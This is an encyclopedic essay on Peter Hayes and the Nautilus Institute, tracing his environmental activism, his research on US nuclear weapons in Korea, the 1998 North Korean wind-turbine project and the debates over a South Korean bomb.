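# Peter Hayes: founder of the Nautilus Institute and analyst of nuclear weapons in Korea

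## From environmental campaigner to head of a think tank

Peter Hayes, born in Melbourne in 1953, is an analyst of nuclear weapons and energy policy, and the co-founder and executive director of the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, a think tank in Berkeley, California. He has written about nuclear weapons in Korea since the 1980s. His books and reports deal with the nuclear weapons that the United States kept in South Korea, with ways of bargaining North Korea out of its own arsenal and, since about 2016, with the systems through which nuclear-armed states would launch their weapons or hold them back. (Two other authors have nearly the same name: Peter F. Hayes, a historian of the Holocaust, and Peter L. Hays, who writes on AI and nuclear command.)

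Korea is among the places where a local war could most easily turn nuclear, and few people have worked on that danger in as many ways as Hayes. He has obtained and published American military documents. On one of his seven trips to North Korea, he and a small team put up wind turbines in a village. Others dispute his conclusions, especially his belief that practical cooperation can change the North Korean government's behavior.

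### Korea and the nuclear promise

Japan ruled Korea until Japan's defeat in 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union then divided the peninsula at the 38th parallel, and by 1948 the North had a communist government and the South had one allied with Washington. The North invaded the South in 1950. The war ended three years later in an armistice, and the two sides have never signed a peace treaty.

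Since then the United States has protected South Korea partly through extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. To back the promise, it kept tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea from 1958 to 1991. Tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, have a shorter range and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The promise has to convince the ally as well as the enemy, because an ally that no longer trusts it has a reason to build its own bomb. South Korea began working toward one in the 1970s. *Regional Rivalries and Nuclear Responses*, an American study of the episode that the Nautilus Institute obtained and posted online, names "lowered confidence in outside guarantees" as probably the main cause of such ambitions in the region.

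A nuclear promise also depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These are the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

### Paris, Melbourne and Nairobi

The record of Hayes's early years comes largely from Hayes himself. He wrote *Founding Friends of the Earth Australia* (Hayes, 2015) some four decades after the events, and in it he admits to a bad memory for names and a view centered on Melbourne, and asks other activists to fill the gaps. He grew up on a dairy farm near Westernport Bay, where his parents organized a campaign against the industries moving onto the shore. France was then testing nuclear weapons at Mururoa, an atoll in the South Pacific, and the family knew that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was settling on their grass and getting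 into the milk.

In November 1972 Hayes left the University of Melbourne without a degree and went to Europe to organize against the tests. By early 1973 he was in Paris, working with Brice Lalonde, a former student leader who headed the French branch of Friends of the Earth, an international environmental network. They looked for allies across French politics, including the communist trade unions. Hayes joined a peace march from London to Paris, which riot police blocked at the Belgian border in May. In June protesters chained themselves to pillars in Notre-Dame, and Hayes's job was to stay out of jail and arrange their bail. He and Lalonde also came up with a "battalion of peace", consisting of a Catholic priest, a nonviolence campaigner, a French general who had turned pacifist, and Lalonde himself. The four reached the waters off Mururoa and boarded a protest ship, the *Fri*. French commandos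 seized it on July 17, 1973. France continued its tests that month, although Australia had won a World Court order against them in June.

The campaign had not stopped the tests, but Hayes came home with a theory of organizing. From the French left he took the idea of a loose federation of self-managed groups, which no government or party could capture because nobody was in charge of it. He had also studied the 1968 student rebels' idea of an "action-image", a protest that appeals to values most people already hold, sets them against a practice the protesters oppose, and offers a glimpse of what might replace it. The North Korean wind turbines of 1998 would fit that description fairly well.

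In late 1973 Hayes set about building Friends of the Earth Australia, though he notes that a couple of tiny groups were already using the name. The new group worked from a Melbourne terrace house that belonged to his sister and her partner. It helped send a yacht to Mururoa in 1974 and published a bulletin to raise money for the voyage. The bulletin grew into the magazine *Chain Reaction*. In the magazine's 2026 anniversary issue, the campaigner Jim Green names Hayes, Barbara Hutton and Neil Barrett among the founding editors. This only partly supports Hayes's memoir, since Green tells the story of the magazine's origins mostly in Hayes's words.

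A broadcast debate on uranium in late 1973 or early 1974 did much to set the group's direction. A supporter of mining said that Australia was encouraging a French company to mine uranium, which France then made into bombs and exploded in the Pacific, and asked whether it was consistent to protest only against the explosions. Hayes thought the objection was fair. He began to trace the foreign companies in Australian uranium mining, found American and Japanese firms as well as French ones, and came to treat weapons, reactors, mining and Aboriginal land rights as one connected problem. In 1974 a delegation took the matter to the minerals minister, Rex Connor, who by Hayes's account shouted at them to get out. Friends of the Earth turned instead to the local branches of the governing Labor Party, and Hayes spoke at 20 or 30 of them, showing a film about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

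The move to Nairobi came out of a proposal of his own. The United Nations Environment Programme has its headquarters there, and at a meeting of campaign groups alongside its governing council in June 1974 Hayes suggested a permanent office through which such groups could deal with the agency. A year later the groups needed someone to run it. Those from rich countries wanted a director from the North and those from poor countries wanted one from the South; a radical Australian whom both sides knew was acceptable to both. Hayes became the first director of the Environment Liaison Centre in October 1975 and stayed for the one year to which he had agreed. (The author biography on the website 38 North dates the post to 1974–76, which does not fit his own chronology.)

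Hayes describes the center as a snake pit, where established organizations in Geneva wanted to control both the money and the access to the UN. He won the dispute over money only after threatening to resign. The center's main product was a worldwide survey of environmental groups, which found hundreds in poor countries that had been unknown outside their own districts. Its staff also began a confidential investigation of the Jonglei Canal, a plan to drain much of a vast wetland in southern Sudan and send the water down the Nile.

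### Berkeley and the beginnings of Nautilus

By the end of 1976 Hayes was tired of institutional politics and wanted to study, to back his campaigns with what he called "hard data and undeniable arguments." On the way home he stopped in California and met John Holdren, the founder of the Energy and Resources Group, a new interdisciplinary program at the University of California, Berkeley. Hayes had never finished his first degree, but with recommendations from the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the conservationist David Brower, among others, he secured a place on condition that he complete it.

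He returned to Melbourne in 1977 to take the one or two subjects he still lacked, chiefly history. That year he also led a two-volume study for Australian aid organizations, *Atoms for the Poor?*, which argued against the claim that nuclear power would bring electricity to the world's poor. In September he left for Berkeley, where he earned a master's degree in 1979 and then a doctorate on non-proliferation regimes in Northeast Asia (the treaties, inspections and pressures that keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons). The MacArthur Foundation's *Peter J. Hayes* (2000) dates the doctorate to 1988, but Hayes's own list of qualifications gives 1989.

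Sources disagree about when the Nautilus Institute was founded. The institute's *History* gives 1992, but its curriculum vitae for Hayes, *Peter Hayes*, lists him as co-founder from 1977. The Filipino sociologist Walden Bello, in an interview with New Left Review, remembered setting it up in 1979 with Hayes and the economist Lyuba Zarsky. Bello's date fits the other evidence best, since Hayes reached California only in late 1977 and a Nautilus imprint appears on his publications from 1981. In *American Nuclear Hegemony in Korea*, Hayes (1988) gave his address as "Nautilus Pacific Research" in Leverett, Massachusetts. The organization probably took its present form in 1992.

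Bello also describes how Hayes went from environmental campaigning to writing about American forces in Korea. Hayes and his colleagues wanted to study the links between energy and politics, and they started with a nuclear power plant in the Philippines, then under the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos. They moved on to American bases and deployments across the Pacific, the subject of *American Lake*, which Hayes, Zarsky and Bello wrote together. Hayes also covered the reactor trade with South Korea in a 1982 article on the American export bank that financed it. He earned part of his living as a consultant on rural electricity, with assignments in Somalia and Pakistan. He published at least one article on the Philippine plant under the name John Harris.

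### How the institute works

The institute's stated purpose is to make the world "peaceful, equitable, and sustainable" by helping people in many countries solve shared problems together. It has worked mostly on nuclear weapons and energy in Northeast Asia, but also on corporate conduct, air pollution across the Pacific and a sailing program for young people in San Francisco Bay.

Nautilus's method owes a good deal to the environmental campaigning of the 1970s. The institute has always been small, and it gets its reach from a network of outside specialists whom it brings together and whose papers it publishes free of charge. Its main outlet is NAPSNet, the Nautilus Peace and Security network, an online news and essay service on security in Northeast Asia that dates from the early 1990s and has had 10,000 daily readers by the institute's own count. Nautilus also requests government documents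 under the US Freedom of Information Act and posts what it receives, including former official secrets, a practice that recalls the "Leak Bureau" Friends of the Earth Australia used to advertise to whistleblowers. These documents may be the institute's most durable contribution, since other researchers can check them whatever they think of Hayes's conclusions. The institute also makes the larger claim that its projects reduced the danger of nuclear war in Korea, but the only source for this is the institute itself.

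Nautilus gets most of its money from American foundations, although in 1973 Hayes thought American conservation groups depended too much on private donors. The largest series of grants on public record is from the MacArthur Foundation, whose *Nautilus Institute* list shows fifteen awards between 1993 and 2025, worth just under $6 million in total. Nearly all paid for particular projects, which puts an organization at risk of a shortfall whenever one project ends and no other replaces it. The biggest, $1.05 million over three years from 2007, supported technical work for the talks on North Korea's nuclear program and efforts to keep nuclear power in Southeast Asia from leading to weapons. Three awards between 2011 and 2016, worth $1.43 million, concerned the storage of used reactor fuel, first in Japan and then more widely, and several later ones paid for research on NC3.

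### Posts and honors

Hayes returned to Australia for a time after his doctorate. According to 38 North's *Peter Hayes*, he was deputy director of the Commission for the Future, an Australian government body, from 1989 to 1991. During those years he published *Pacific Powderkeg*, his book on American nuclear weapons in Korea. He was later professor of international relations at RMIT University in Melbourne. The MacArthur Foundation listed him in that post in January 2005, and he still held it in October 2006. He is now an honorary professor at the University of Sydney's Center for International Security Studies. He was also research director of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, which works on nuclear disarmament, from 2019 to 2021, and he still advises it. The Toda Peace Institute's *Peter Hayes* describes his current project as making the commanders of nuclear weapons more accountable.

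Hayes's best-known honor is the MacArthur Fellowship he received in 2000, often called the "genius" grant. The foundation praised him for "nongovernmental diplomacy of the highest order" and credited the wind project with showing that windmills could be a viable alternative to nuclear power in North Korea. Hayes was more modest, telling a reporter that December for the Los Angeles Times article *Windmill Project Propels a Quixotic Quest* that "North Korea is not a windy place" and that windmills would not work everywhere. The foundation had already made two small grants to the institute before awarding the fellowship.

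The newspaper called Nautilus one of America's smallest think tanks, and a staff member said it had 15 people. It has since shrunk a great deal. The institute took in about $880,000 in 2019. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation gave it $250,000 for general running costs, but did not make another award until 2025. The institute's 2026 web page *Staff* lists only Hayes and describes the Seoul office as "currently inactive". Hayes has continued to publish, and between February and July 2026 he released three studies based on US Strategic Command's rules and practices for nuclear weapons.

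With the 2025 award of $20,000, Hayes moved back toward the environmental work he began with. He and Peter Gleick, an expert on fresh water, are recording conversations with specialists about heatwaves, floods, fires and droughts that climate change makes worse. They are looking for measures that a town or district can take by itself to both protect people and cut greenhouse gas emissions. Hayes made a similar case in the January 2026 issue of *Chain Reaction*, writing that survival over the next generation would depend on "bottom-up, networked governance" and on rebuilding life-support systems place by place.

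## The argument of Pacific Powderkeg

Hayes studied nuclear weapons across the Pacific before he focused on Korea. In *American Lake* (1986), he, Zarsky and Bello argued that a third world war was as likely to break out in the Pacific as in Europe or the Middle East. By their account, the United States took on more bases and allies after 1945 than its conventional forces could protect, and came to rely on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. That reliance shaped American actions in Korea, in the Taiwan Strait crisis of the late 1950s and in Vietnam, and each time it drew the United States further into the region.

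The middle of the book inventories the Pacific Command, which had more than 300,000 troops and responsibility for nearly half the earth's surface, along with the missile test ranges, the allies that provided bases, and the ground stations and satellites that connected the system. Char Miller (1988), reviewing *American Lake* in Pacific Studies, thought these chapters its major contribution. The authors worried especially about the Tomahawk, a cruise missile for ships and submarines. In 1984 only five ships in the Pacific Fleet could attack land targets with nuclear weapons. The authors expected about fifty to have that ability by 1990, and thought the "tempo for nuclear war" might rise tenfold as well. That inference is weak, because the danger need not rise in proportion to the number of ships.

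The authors wanted both superpowers to pull their nuclear forces back from the region. They did not expect either to do so willingly, so they looked to allied governments and protest movements to force the change through nuclear-free zones in Korea, Japan, China and the Philippines. They urged Australia to leave ANZUS, its alliance with the United States and New Zealand, to make Washington choose between arms control and nuclear superiority.

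Foreign Affairs called the analysis "alarmist" and the solutions "simplistic". Miller was kinder but objected to the treatment of the Soviet Union, which gets two of the twenty chapters. The authors believed that Soviet forces in the Far East could do little more than defend. Miller pointed to Soviet missile tests in the northern Pacific in 1987, though he also cited research for the State Department that found limited Soviet influence among the islands. The imbalance arose partly because the authors could request American military files under the Freedom of Information Act, while the Soviet Union had no such law.

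Hayes supplied a theory in his 1988 article for the Journal of Peace Research, *American Nuclear Hegemony in Korea* (his own lists of publications have "in the Pacific" in the title). He took the word hegemony from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it to mean rule by consent as well as force. In a later essay, *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Hayes wrote that allied elites accepted American leadership because they believed in extended deterrence, because their institutions were tied to American ones, and because the United States had unmatched nuclear forces. In return, Washington guaranteed that no adversary would break out of the system. A 2011 essay by Hayes refers to the 1988 article and limits the word hegemony to this nuclear sense.

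South Korea fits the definition imperfectly. Its elite may have consented to American leadership, but it had little information on which to consent to the nuclear weapons themselves. In *US Deployment of Nuclear Weapons in 1950s South Korea* (2009), the South Korean scholar Lee Jae-Bong notes that Washington told its NATO allies the type, number and location of the nuclear weapons on their territory but never told Seoul. In 1987 the South Korean defense minister told parliament that he did not know whether there were any in the country.

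### From the dissertation to the book

*Pacific Powderkeg* (1990), subtitled *American Nuclear Dilemmas in Korea*, covers the period from the first decision to bring nuclear weapons into the Korean conflict to the time of writing. In Hayes's account, four decades of American strategy had produced a deadly standoff. He then examines the choices Washington faced. Hayes had finished his doctorate, on a closely related subject, the year before. The book and the dissertation probably share much of their research, but Hayes's list of publications does not describe the book as a revised dissertation.

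Sources give different publication dates for both books. The Nautilus Institute's *About Nautilus* wrongly dates *American Lake* to 1984. The library record for the Penguin paperback has 1986, as does a Manila edition that lists Bello first. The 1987 date in Hayes's own list belongs to a later edition. That list dates *Pacific Powderkeg* to 1990, and one book catalog gives October 28, 1990, but a bookseller's record dates the first printing to 1991. Most likely the book went on sale late in 1990 and some copies or catalogs were dated 1991. A Korean edition followed in 1993.

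### How the weapons reached South Korea

The State Department released its main papers on the deployment in 1993 and 1994, after *Pacific Powderkeg* was published. Lee's history draws on them and treats saving money as the main motive for the deployment. The Korean War had deepened the American budget deficit. The United States had already cut its troops in Korea from more than 300,000 at the armistice to about 50,000, but it was still paying for a South Korean army of some 720,000. In September 1956 President Eisenhower complained about spending $800 million a year on South Korea while keeping troops there. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had argued that the only way to save money was to modernize the American forces, including with nuclear weapons.

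South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, refused to shrink his army, with which he still hoped to conquer the North. Lee interprets the nuclear weapons as partly a way to coax Rhee into accepting cuts. This fitted Eisenhower's wider "New Look" policy, which Hyun (2015) describes as combining American nuclear weapons with Asian armies to contain communism without exhausting the American economy. Washington had other motives too. Rhee was over 80, and American officials feared that the North might invade in the confusion after his death. Some of the weapons on offer were also nearly obsolete in Europe.

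Paragraph 13(d) of the armistice barred either side from bringing in reinforcing weapons, and inspectors from four neutral countries were supposed to check compliance. The Americans argued that the North was building up its forces out of the inspectors' sight and that the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors in the South were spying. The US-led United Nations Command expelled the inspection teams from the South in June 1956 and renounced the paragraph a year later. Lee accepts that violations were hard to prove, so the papers do not establish who broke the agreement first.

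The army was impatient to deploy nuclear weapons in Korea. In a *Memorandum From the Secretary of the Army* (1957), Wilber Brucker told the secretary of defense that the modernization of American forces there was "an illusion" without the Honest John rocket and the 280-millimeter gun, both of which could fire nuclear warheads. The diplomats were less keen. *New Evidence on the Origins of U.S. Deployments 1958-1991* (2019), from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, records the fear of Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that "these great monsters" would be disastrous for America's political position. The Pentagon and the Budget Bureau won by arguing that the weapons would save money.

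The first nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in January 1958. Kristensen and Norris (2017) count about 150 warheads that month, for the Honest John rocket, the 280-millimeter gun, a smaller howitzer and nuclear landmines. In a 1953 test, the 280-millimeter gun had fired a 15-kiloton shell, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By the mid-1970s, outside researchers assumed the total had reached at least several hundred.

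### What they were for

American officials gave more than one purpose for their forces in Korea. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said in 1975 that the troops were there less to stop a North Korean attack than to restrain other regional powers, but he also threatened nuclear retaliation if the North attacked. The North had no nuclear weapons then, so carrying out that threat would have meant using them first.

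Hayes's way of working with official documents is easiest to follow in a later essay, *Nuclear Warfighting to Defeat a DPRK Attack* (2014). He starts from *Regional Rivalries and Nuclear Responses*, the 1978 study that Nautilus obtained, in which analysts at the firm Pan Heuristics had asked how many nuclear weapons it would take to stop an invasion. (The analysts imagined South Korean weapons, but Hayes points out that American ones would have the same effects.) An attacking division covers about 20 square kilometers. The corridor toward Seoul is some 30 kilometers long and on average less than 1.5 wide, so it holds at most two and a quarter divisions. A 40-kiloton weapon is effective out to about two kilometers. Along a narrow corridor that destroys roughly a third of a division, and it would take about eight weapons to cover the whole length. Hayes then adds the forces and bases behind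 the front:

| Target | 40-kiloton weapons |
|---|---|
| Division attacking toward Seoul | 1 to 8 |
| Three divisions in the rear, with their supplies | 60 |
| Four railway centers | 4 |
| Five airfields | 50 |
| Total | 115 to 122 |

The study also calculated that matching one 20-kiloton weapon in the corridor with conventional munitions would take about 110,000 artillery shells, or a day's fire from 240 guns, each firing once every three minutes. South Korea had 2,000 guns. Hayes concludes that conventional forces could stop the invasion at least as well as nuclear ones, especially now that bombs and shells have become far more accurate. Nuclear weapons had a clear advantage only against cities. One 40-kiloton bomb on each of North Korea's six largest cities would have killed between 650,000 and a million people, mostly civilians.

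Some of this arithmetic is flawed. Hayes repeats the study's finding that the 2,000 guns could match thirty 20-kiloton weapons a day, and more with cluster shells. At the stated rate of fire they would match eight or nine, and would reach thirty only with cluster shells. Even matching eight or nine would take nearly a million shells a day and require every gun to survive. The total of about 120 weapons also covers only one of the three invasion corridors at the front; eight weapons for each would make it 138. Hayes does not estimate what it would take to destroy the airfields with conventional weapons, although they account for 50 of the warheads. He acknowledges that in the 1970s it might have taken many more sorties. The argument is still persuasive for the fighting on the road to Seoul, because the defenders could keep firing for days without spreading fallout near their own capital.

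A threat to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield was believable only where other weapons would be enough, and a threat against cities was so out of proportion that an enemy might not believe it. This is one of the dilemmas in the book's subtitle, at least as Hayes has since developed it. Another arose from the enemy's training. Hayes, citing *Pacific Powderkeg*, says that North Korean soldiers learned to lie down, take cover and then resume the attack after a nuclear blast. Nobody could know whether they would, so even the simplest plan, a single explosion to halt an attacking column, might fail.

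Crises increased the danger. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over a tree in the border zone, and the United States answered with a show of force. Hayes (2018), in *The August 1976 Incident Revisited*, calls it the last nearly nuclear war in Korea, and believes that no president since has let such a dangerous situation develop without keeping the decision to escalate in the White House. Richard Nixon had considered escalation in 1969, after the North shot down an American spy plane. According to *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (2011), which Hayes co-wrote, the preparations included a nuclear attack, but Nixon took no military action. Hayes attributes the outcome of both episodes to luck that should not have been needed, though someone who trusts deterrence can read them as proof that leaders become careful when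 war is close.

In 1990, Washington could keep the weapons where they were, rely on others based far away, or give up nuclear threats in Korea as part of a regional agreement. *American Lake* had already argued for the third option.

### The case for keeping them

Supporters of the deployment had a good answer to Hayes's comparison of bombs and shells. The comparison measures what each would do in a war, and the nuclear weapons were there to prevent one. Even if the chance of nuclear use is small, a North Korean general cannot mass troops in a narrow valley, and troops who spread out are easier for conventional forces to beat. South Korea's defense minister made a similar point in 1987, when he said that admitting to having no nuclear weapons might embolden the North.

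The deployment was also cheap. Washington had cut its garrison by more than four-fifths since the armistice, and the North did not invade again during the 33 years that the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. The accurate conventional weapons that strengthen Hayes's case today were scarce or nonexistent for much of that time.

Another danger was that South Korea would build its own bomb. Lind and Press (2025) trace its attempt in the 1970s to doubts about American protection after Nixon withdrew troops and told allies to do more for themselves. When Washington demanded that Seoul stop, it could threaten to withdraw both American soldiers and American nuclear weapons, and Seoul gave in. The United States would have had less bargaining power if it had kept neither in South Korea.

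This last argument is weak because hundreds of American warheads were in South Korea at the time. The Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* describes a report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that said President Park Chung-hee had told scientists to build nuclear bombs by 1977. The warheads had not reassured Park while American troops were leaving. The military argument also has a gap. A National Security Council report of July 1956, eighteen months before the first warheads arrived, judged that the South could repel an attack by North Korean forces alone if it had enough supplies. Some 290,000 Chinese troops were also in the North, but even with them the communist side had fewer soldiers than the South and its allies.

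### After the withdrawal

The dispute is over whether the weapons prevented a war or made one more likely, and whether they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons in Korea or helped cause it. Lee argues that American nuclear threats were among the main reasons for the North's own program. After the deployment, he writes, the North dug a vast system of underground shelters and moved its army toward the border. It asked the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons in 1963 and China in 1964, and both refused. If Lee is right about the army, the deployment worsened the problem it was meant to solve, because troops near the border could reach Seoul sooner, which gave American planners a stronger reason to use nuclear weapons early. But the North had invaded once and might do so again, so it also had its own reasons to put its army there.

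In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons home from around the world, and by the end of the year none remained in South Korea. The United States still promised South Korea nuclear protection, but now relied mainly on long-range forces based elsewhere.

The North has not invaded in the 35 years since, slightly longer than the weapons were there. Evidently it was possible to deter an invasion without warheads in South Korea. This does not show that they had been useless before 1991, because much else changed around the same time. The North lost its Soviet backer and its economy collapsed, while the South grew rich and well armed. American troops stayed, and American missiles and bombers could still reach Pyongyang.

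The later history of the North's nuclear program fits Hayes's side of the argument less well. On December 16, 1991, Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute wrote in *Defusing the Korean Bomb* that the North had an extensive nuclear research program and was still refusing international inspection. It let inspectors in the following year, which suggests that the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons helped. But it then came into conflict with the inspectors, and in October 2006 it tested its first bomb. Removing the American weapons was therefore not enough to end the program. The weapons may still have helped to start it, since a government can begin a project out of fear and continue it for prestige, bargaining power or fear of something else. The threat from long-range American weapons also remained. To settle the matter, historians would need to know what North Korean leaders thought in the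 1960s and again in the 1990s, but North Korea has no freedom of information law under which they could request the records.

Hayes did not think the withdrawal had ended the nuclear danger in Korea for good. *The Stalker State* (2006), written days before North Korea's first nuclear test, describes the early 1990s as a brief interlude in which the prospect of nuclear war in Korea had "all but disappeared", and blames three American administrations for letting it return. *4 Decades of Reckoning With North Korea's Nuclear Threat* (2022) describes American nuclear hegemony as unravelling and adding to the uncertainty in both Seoul and Pyongyang. Under Hayes's definition of hegemony, part of the bargain was that no enemy would break out of the system, so a North Korean bomb damages American leadership even if nobody ever uses it.

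### Readers and later use

*American Lake* had the wider audience at first. Editions appeared in Japan, the Philippines and several English-speaking countries, and James Boutilier (1988) reviewed it in the Naval War College Review, a US Navy journal. In the Netherlands, Bert Zeeman's review, *De gevaarlijkste regio van de wereld* ("The most dangerous region in the world"), opened with a war scenario set in the spring of 1991, in which a fictional successor to Ronald Reagan has sent troops to hold American bases in Pakistan and the Philippines. Miller called the book's own imagined war "a leaden fantasy".

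*Pacific Powderkeg* became a standard reference for historians of the subject. The Nautilus Institute credits it with having "provided a voice of reason" on American policy, but there is no sign that it influenced the 1991 withdrawal of American nuclear weapons, which covered much of the world and had more to do with the Soviet Union's collapse. Its Korean edition probably mattered more. Lee recalls that South Korean scholars who began studying the American weapons in the late 1980s had to rely mainly on foreign experts. In 1995, Lee offered a leading newspaper official American proof of the 1958 deployment, but its executives judged the subject too dangerous and printed nothing.

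South Korean politicians have since reopened the debate over whether the weapons should return. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) dates the calls for their return to 2013 and found that these calls had grown louder with each advance in the North's arsenal, though President Moon Jae-in firmly opposed the idea. Hayes had published an essay against it in 2012. Two years later, he used the calculation about the invasion corridors to argue that the weapons would have no useful role even in wartime.

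## Engaging North Korea and opposing a South Korean bomb

After the United States withdrew its nuclear warheads from South Korea in 1991, attention shifted to the North's nuclear program. Hayes has since argued that South Korea should not acquire nuclear weapons and that outsiders should practice "cooperative engagement" with the North, working with it on practical projects such as energy supply to build trust and make agreements possible. Both positions rest on a belief he expressed to the Los Angeles Times in 2000: "A lot of what drives the military is fear or uncertainty." If that is right, joint projects should reduce the fears of North Korea's leaders, while a South Korean bomb would add to them.

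### Seven turbines at Unhari

In 1994 the United States drew up plans to attack North Korea's reactors, which could produce plutonium for weapons. Former president Jimmy Carter mediated, and the North agreed to freeze its nuclear program in return for American-led aid and two reactors of a supposedly safer type. The new reactors were years away, the country had lost its supply of Soviet fuel, and natural disasters had wrecked much of its electrical grid. Hayes thought wind power could supply some of the missing electricity in the countryside, and that a working example might weaken the case for more nuclear plants.

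The Korea Herald's *U.S. Group to Help Set Up Wind Power Plant in North Korea* (1998) reported in March that Nautilus had reached an agreement with North Korea's Anti-Nuclear Peace Committee. The plant's site was Unhari, a village in Onchon County, on the west coast southwest of Pyongyang, though the Los Angeles Times puts it southeast of the capital. The villagers grew rice on reclaimed mudflats. A 25-foot wave had overwhelmed their dykes the year before, according to *Windpower project North Korea* (1998) from WISE, an antinuclear news service.

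The first turbine tower went up in May. The Nautilus Institute's *October 6, 1998 update* (1998) announced that five American engineers had completed seven turbines to power a clinic, a kindergarten and homes. A trade report reproduced in the institute's *DPRK Renewable Energy Project in the Media* says that about 50 North Korean engineers, technicians and laborers also took part, and that the joint team raised the turbines by hand in cabbage fields over five weeks. It gives the total capacity as 11.5 kilowatts but lists only six turbines.

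That is roughly the power five electric kettles use. Matching one large 1,000-megawatt reactor would take about 87,000 such plants in a steady wind. The Unhari project could show that small turbines were useful in a village and that Americans and North Koreans could build something together, but not that the country had no need of nuclear power.

The team also surveyed how the villagers used energy. In October 2000 Hayes returned with a group that built two windmills to pump water for crops and drinking, during a famine that had killed an estimated two million people. Each windmill or turbine cost only $2,500 to $12,000, and the next step was to be a design made from local materials. Wind power has spread very little since. The Stimson Center's *Wind Energy* cites Nautilus estimates of 790 kilowatts for the whole country in 2015 and about 1.6 megawatts in 2020, less than one large modern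 turbine can produce. At 100 meters above the ground, the wind carries more energy on average in North Korea than in the South, so a lack of wind is not the main obstacle, but towers that people can raise by hand do not reach that high.

Mitchell Reiss, a former American negotiator with North Korea, admired the project but doubted its strategic value. He told the Los Angeles Times that cooperation might be "helpful on the margins", but that no number of windmills would persuade the North to dismantle its weapons program. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment replied, in effect, that such marginal help mattered, because Hayes was doing locally what big institutions could not or would not do. Later events support Reiss's doubts. The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, and the North tested a bomb four years later. The institute may still have reduced the danger of war, as it claims, since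 personal contacts can help without leaving a public record, but nothing that happened at Unhari confirms this.

### Information as a form of engagement

NAPSNet has also sought differing views. One of its first online forums, in 1997, carried Norton's *Ending the Korean Armistice*, a study of the legal steps needed to replace the armistice with a lasting peace. The organizers planned to follow it with views from both Koreas, Russia, Japan, China, Australia and Britain. NAPSNet still asks readers for replies and publishes people who disagree with Hayes, who still wants to reverse the North's nuclear status, though slowly. In 2022, for instance, the Russian scholar Anastasia Barannikova wrote there that the region had already accepted that status and that trying to reverse it would be destabilizing.

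The energy work was more technical. Von Hippel, Savage and Hayes (2002), in *The DPRK Energy Sector*, estimated the North's energy balance for 2000 and proposed ways to rebuild the sector. An energy balance records how much coal, oil, wood and electricity a country produces or imports, how much it loses in conversion and transmission, and who uses the rest. Anyone who wants to trade energy for nuclear concessions needs this information, because an offer is useless if the grid cannot carry the power or the factories cannot burn the fuel. North Korea publishes few statistics, so the report relies on estimates. The Korea Energy Economics Institute, a South Korean research body, commissioned it, which suggests that people close to policy found the estimates useful.

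### Park Chung-hee's program

Hayes's case against a South Korean bomb begins with the country's first attempt to build one. The idea predated Park's government. According to the Wilson Center, Syngman Rhee supported nuclear energy research in the late 1950s with weapons as a distant goal, and the public had little objection to the bomb, which it credited with ending Japanese rule.

Hayes and Chung-in Moon reconstructed South Korea's 1970s nuclear weapons program in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (2011), drawing chiefly on a June 1978 CIA study. The agency had released the study in 2005, but hardly anyone had noticed. Moon is a South Korean political scientist who had served as an ambassador for international security.

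Park authorized work on a warhead in December 1974. By 1975 a secret military effort, Project 890, had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. About fifty people worked on the nuclear design and, in the CIA's judgment, made little progress amid "internal squabbling and technical incompetence". The missile team, which was five times as large, was rebuilding an American air-defense missile, the Nike-Hercules, to hit ground targets up to 350 kilometers away. The government looked to France, Belgium and Canada for plutonium. The Belgian plant alone could have separated enough for about one bomb a year.

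India's nuclear test of May 1974 had alarmed nuclear suppliers. Washington and Ottawa threatened the financing of the power reactors South Korea had ordered, and American officials told Park's ministers that the alliance was at risk. Park ended the French negotiations in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 that December. Missile work resumed in September 1977, after President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and an infantry division. In 1978 the CIA found no sign of warhead design, uranium enrichment, reprocessing or a stock of bomb material. It also noted that nobody in Seoul had written a study of the arguments for and against nuclear weapons, or decided who would control them.

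Hayes and Moon conclude that Park wanted the bomb mostly for political and symbolic reasons, and that pursuing it did the country serious harm. Their evidence partly contradicts the first claim, because Park also had a military aim. He wanted missiles that could threaten Pyongyang as Northern artillery threatened Seoul. They attribute his retreat in 1976 primarily to demonstrations of American commitment, including the show of force after the killings in the border zone that August. The CIA thought that Seoul's later nuclear decisions would depend above all on how reliable that commitment looked, so an advocate of a South Korean bomb could cite Hayes and Moon's study today.

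### The objections of 2022

By October 2022 North Korea had a nuclear arsenal, and more South Koreans were calling for one of their own. In *4 Decades of Reckoning With North Korea's Nuclear Threat*, Hayes sorts these advocates by motive. Some want to frighten China into restraining Pyongyang, others want firmer American promises, and others want an independent force like those of Britain and France. He finds four flaws in their proposals.

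He thinks they fail to consider Kim Jong Un's perspective. A threat of retaliation has to be believable to deter a first strike, and the United States has submarines that the North cannot find and hundreds of land-based missiles. South Korea would need years to build and test warheads and a command system, and would be open to attack throughout. Kim would also consider who was likely to strike him first, and Southern leaders had spoken openly of a "decapitation" strike to kill him in a crisis. The South lacks the satellites to track him, so it would have to hit many places at once. A small Southern arsenal would therefore add little to deterrence and would give Kim a new reason to fire before he lost the chance.

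This is Hayes's best argument, and it depends partly on who governs in Seoul. Hayes was thinking of then-President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had publicly threatened pre-emption. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026) reported that the South's present leader was calling for sanctions to be eased. Kim would have less to fear from a government like that, but a South Korean arsenal would remain after it left office.

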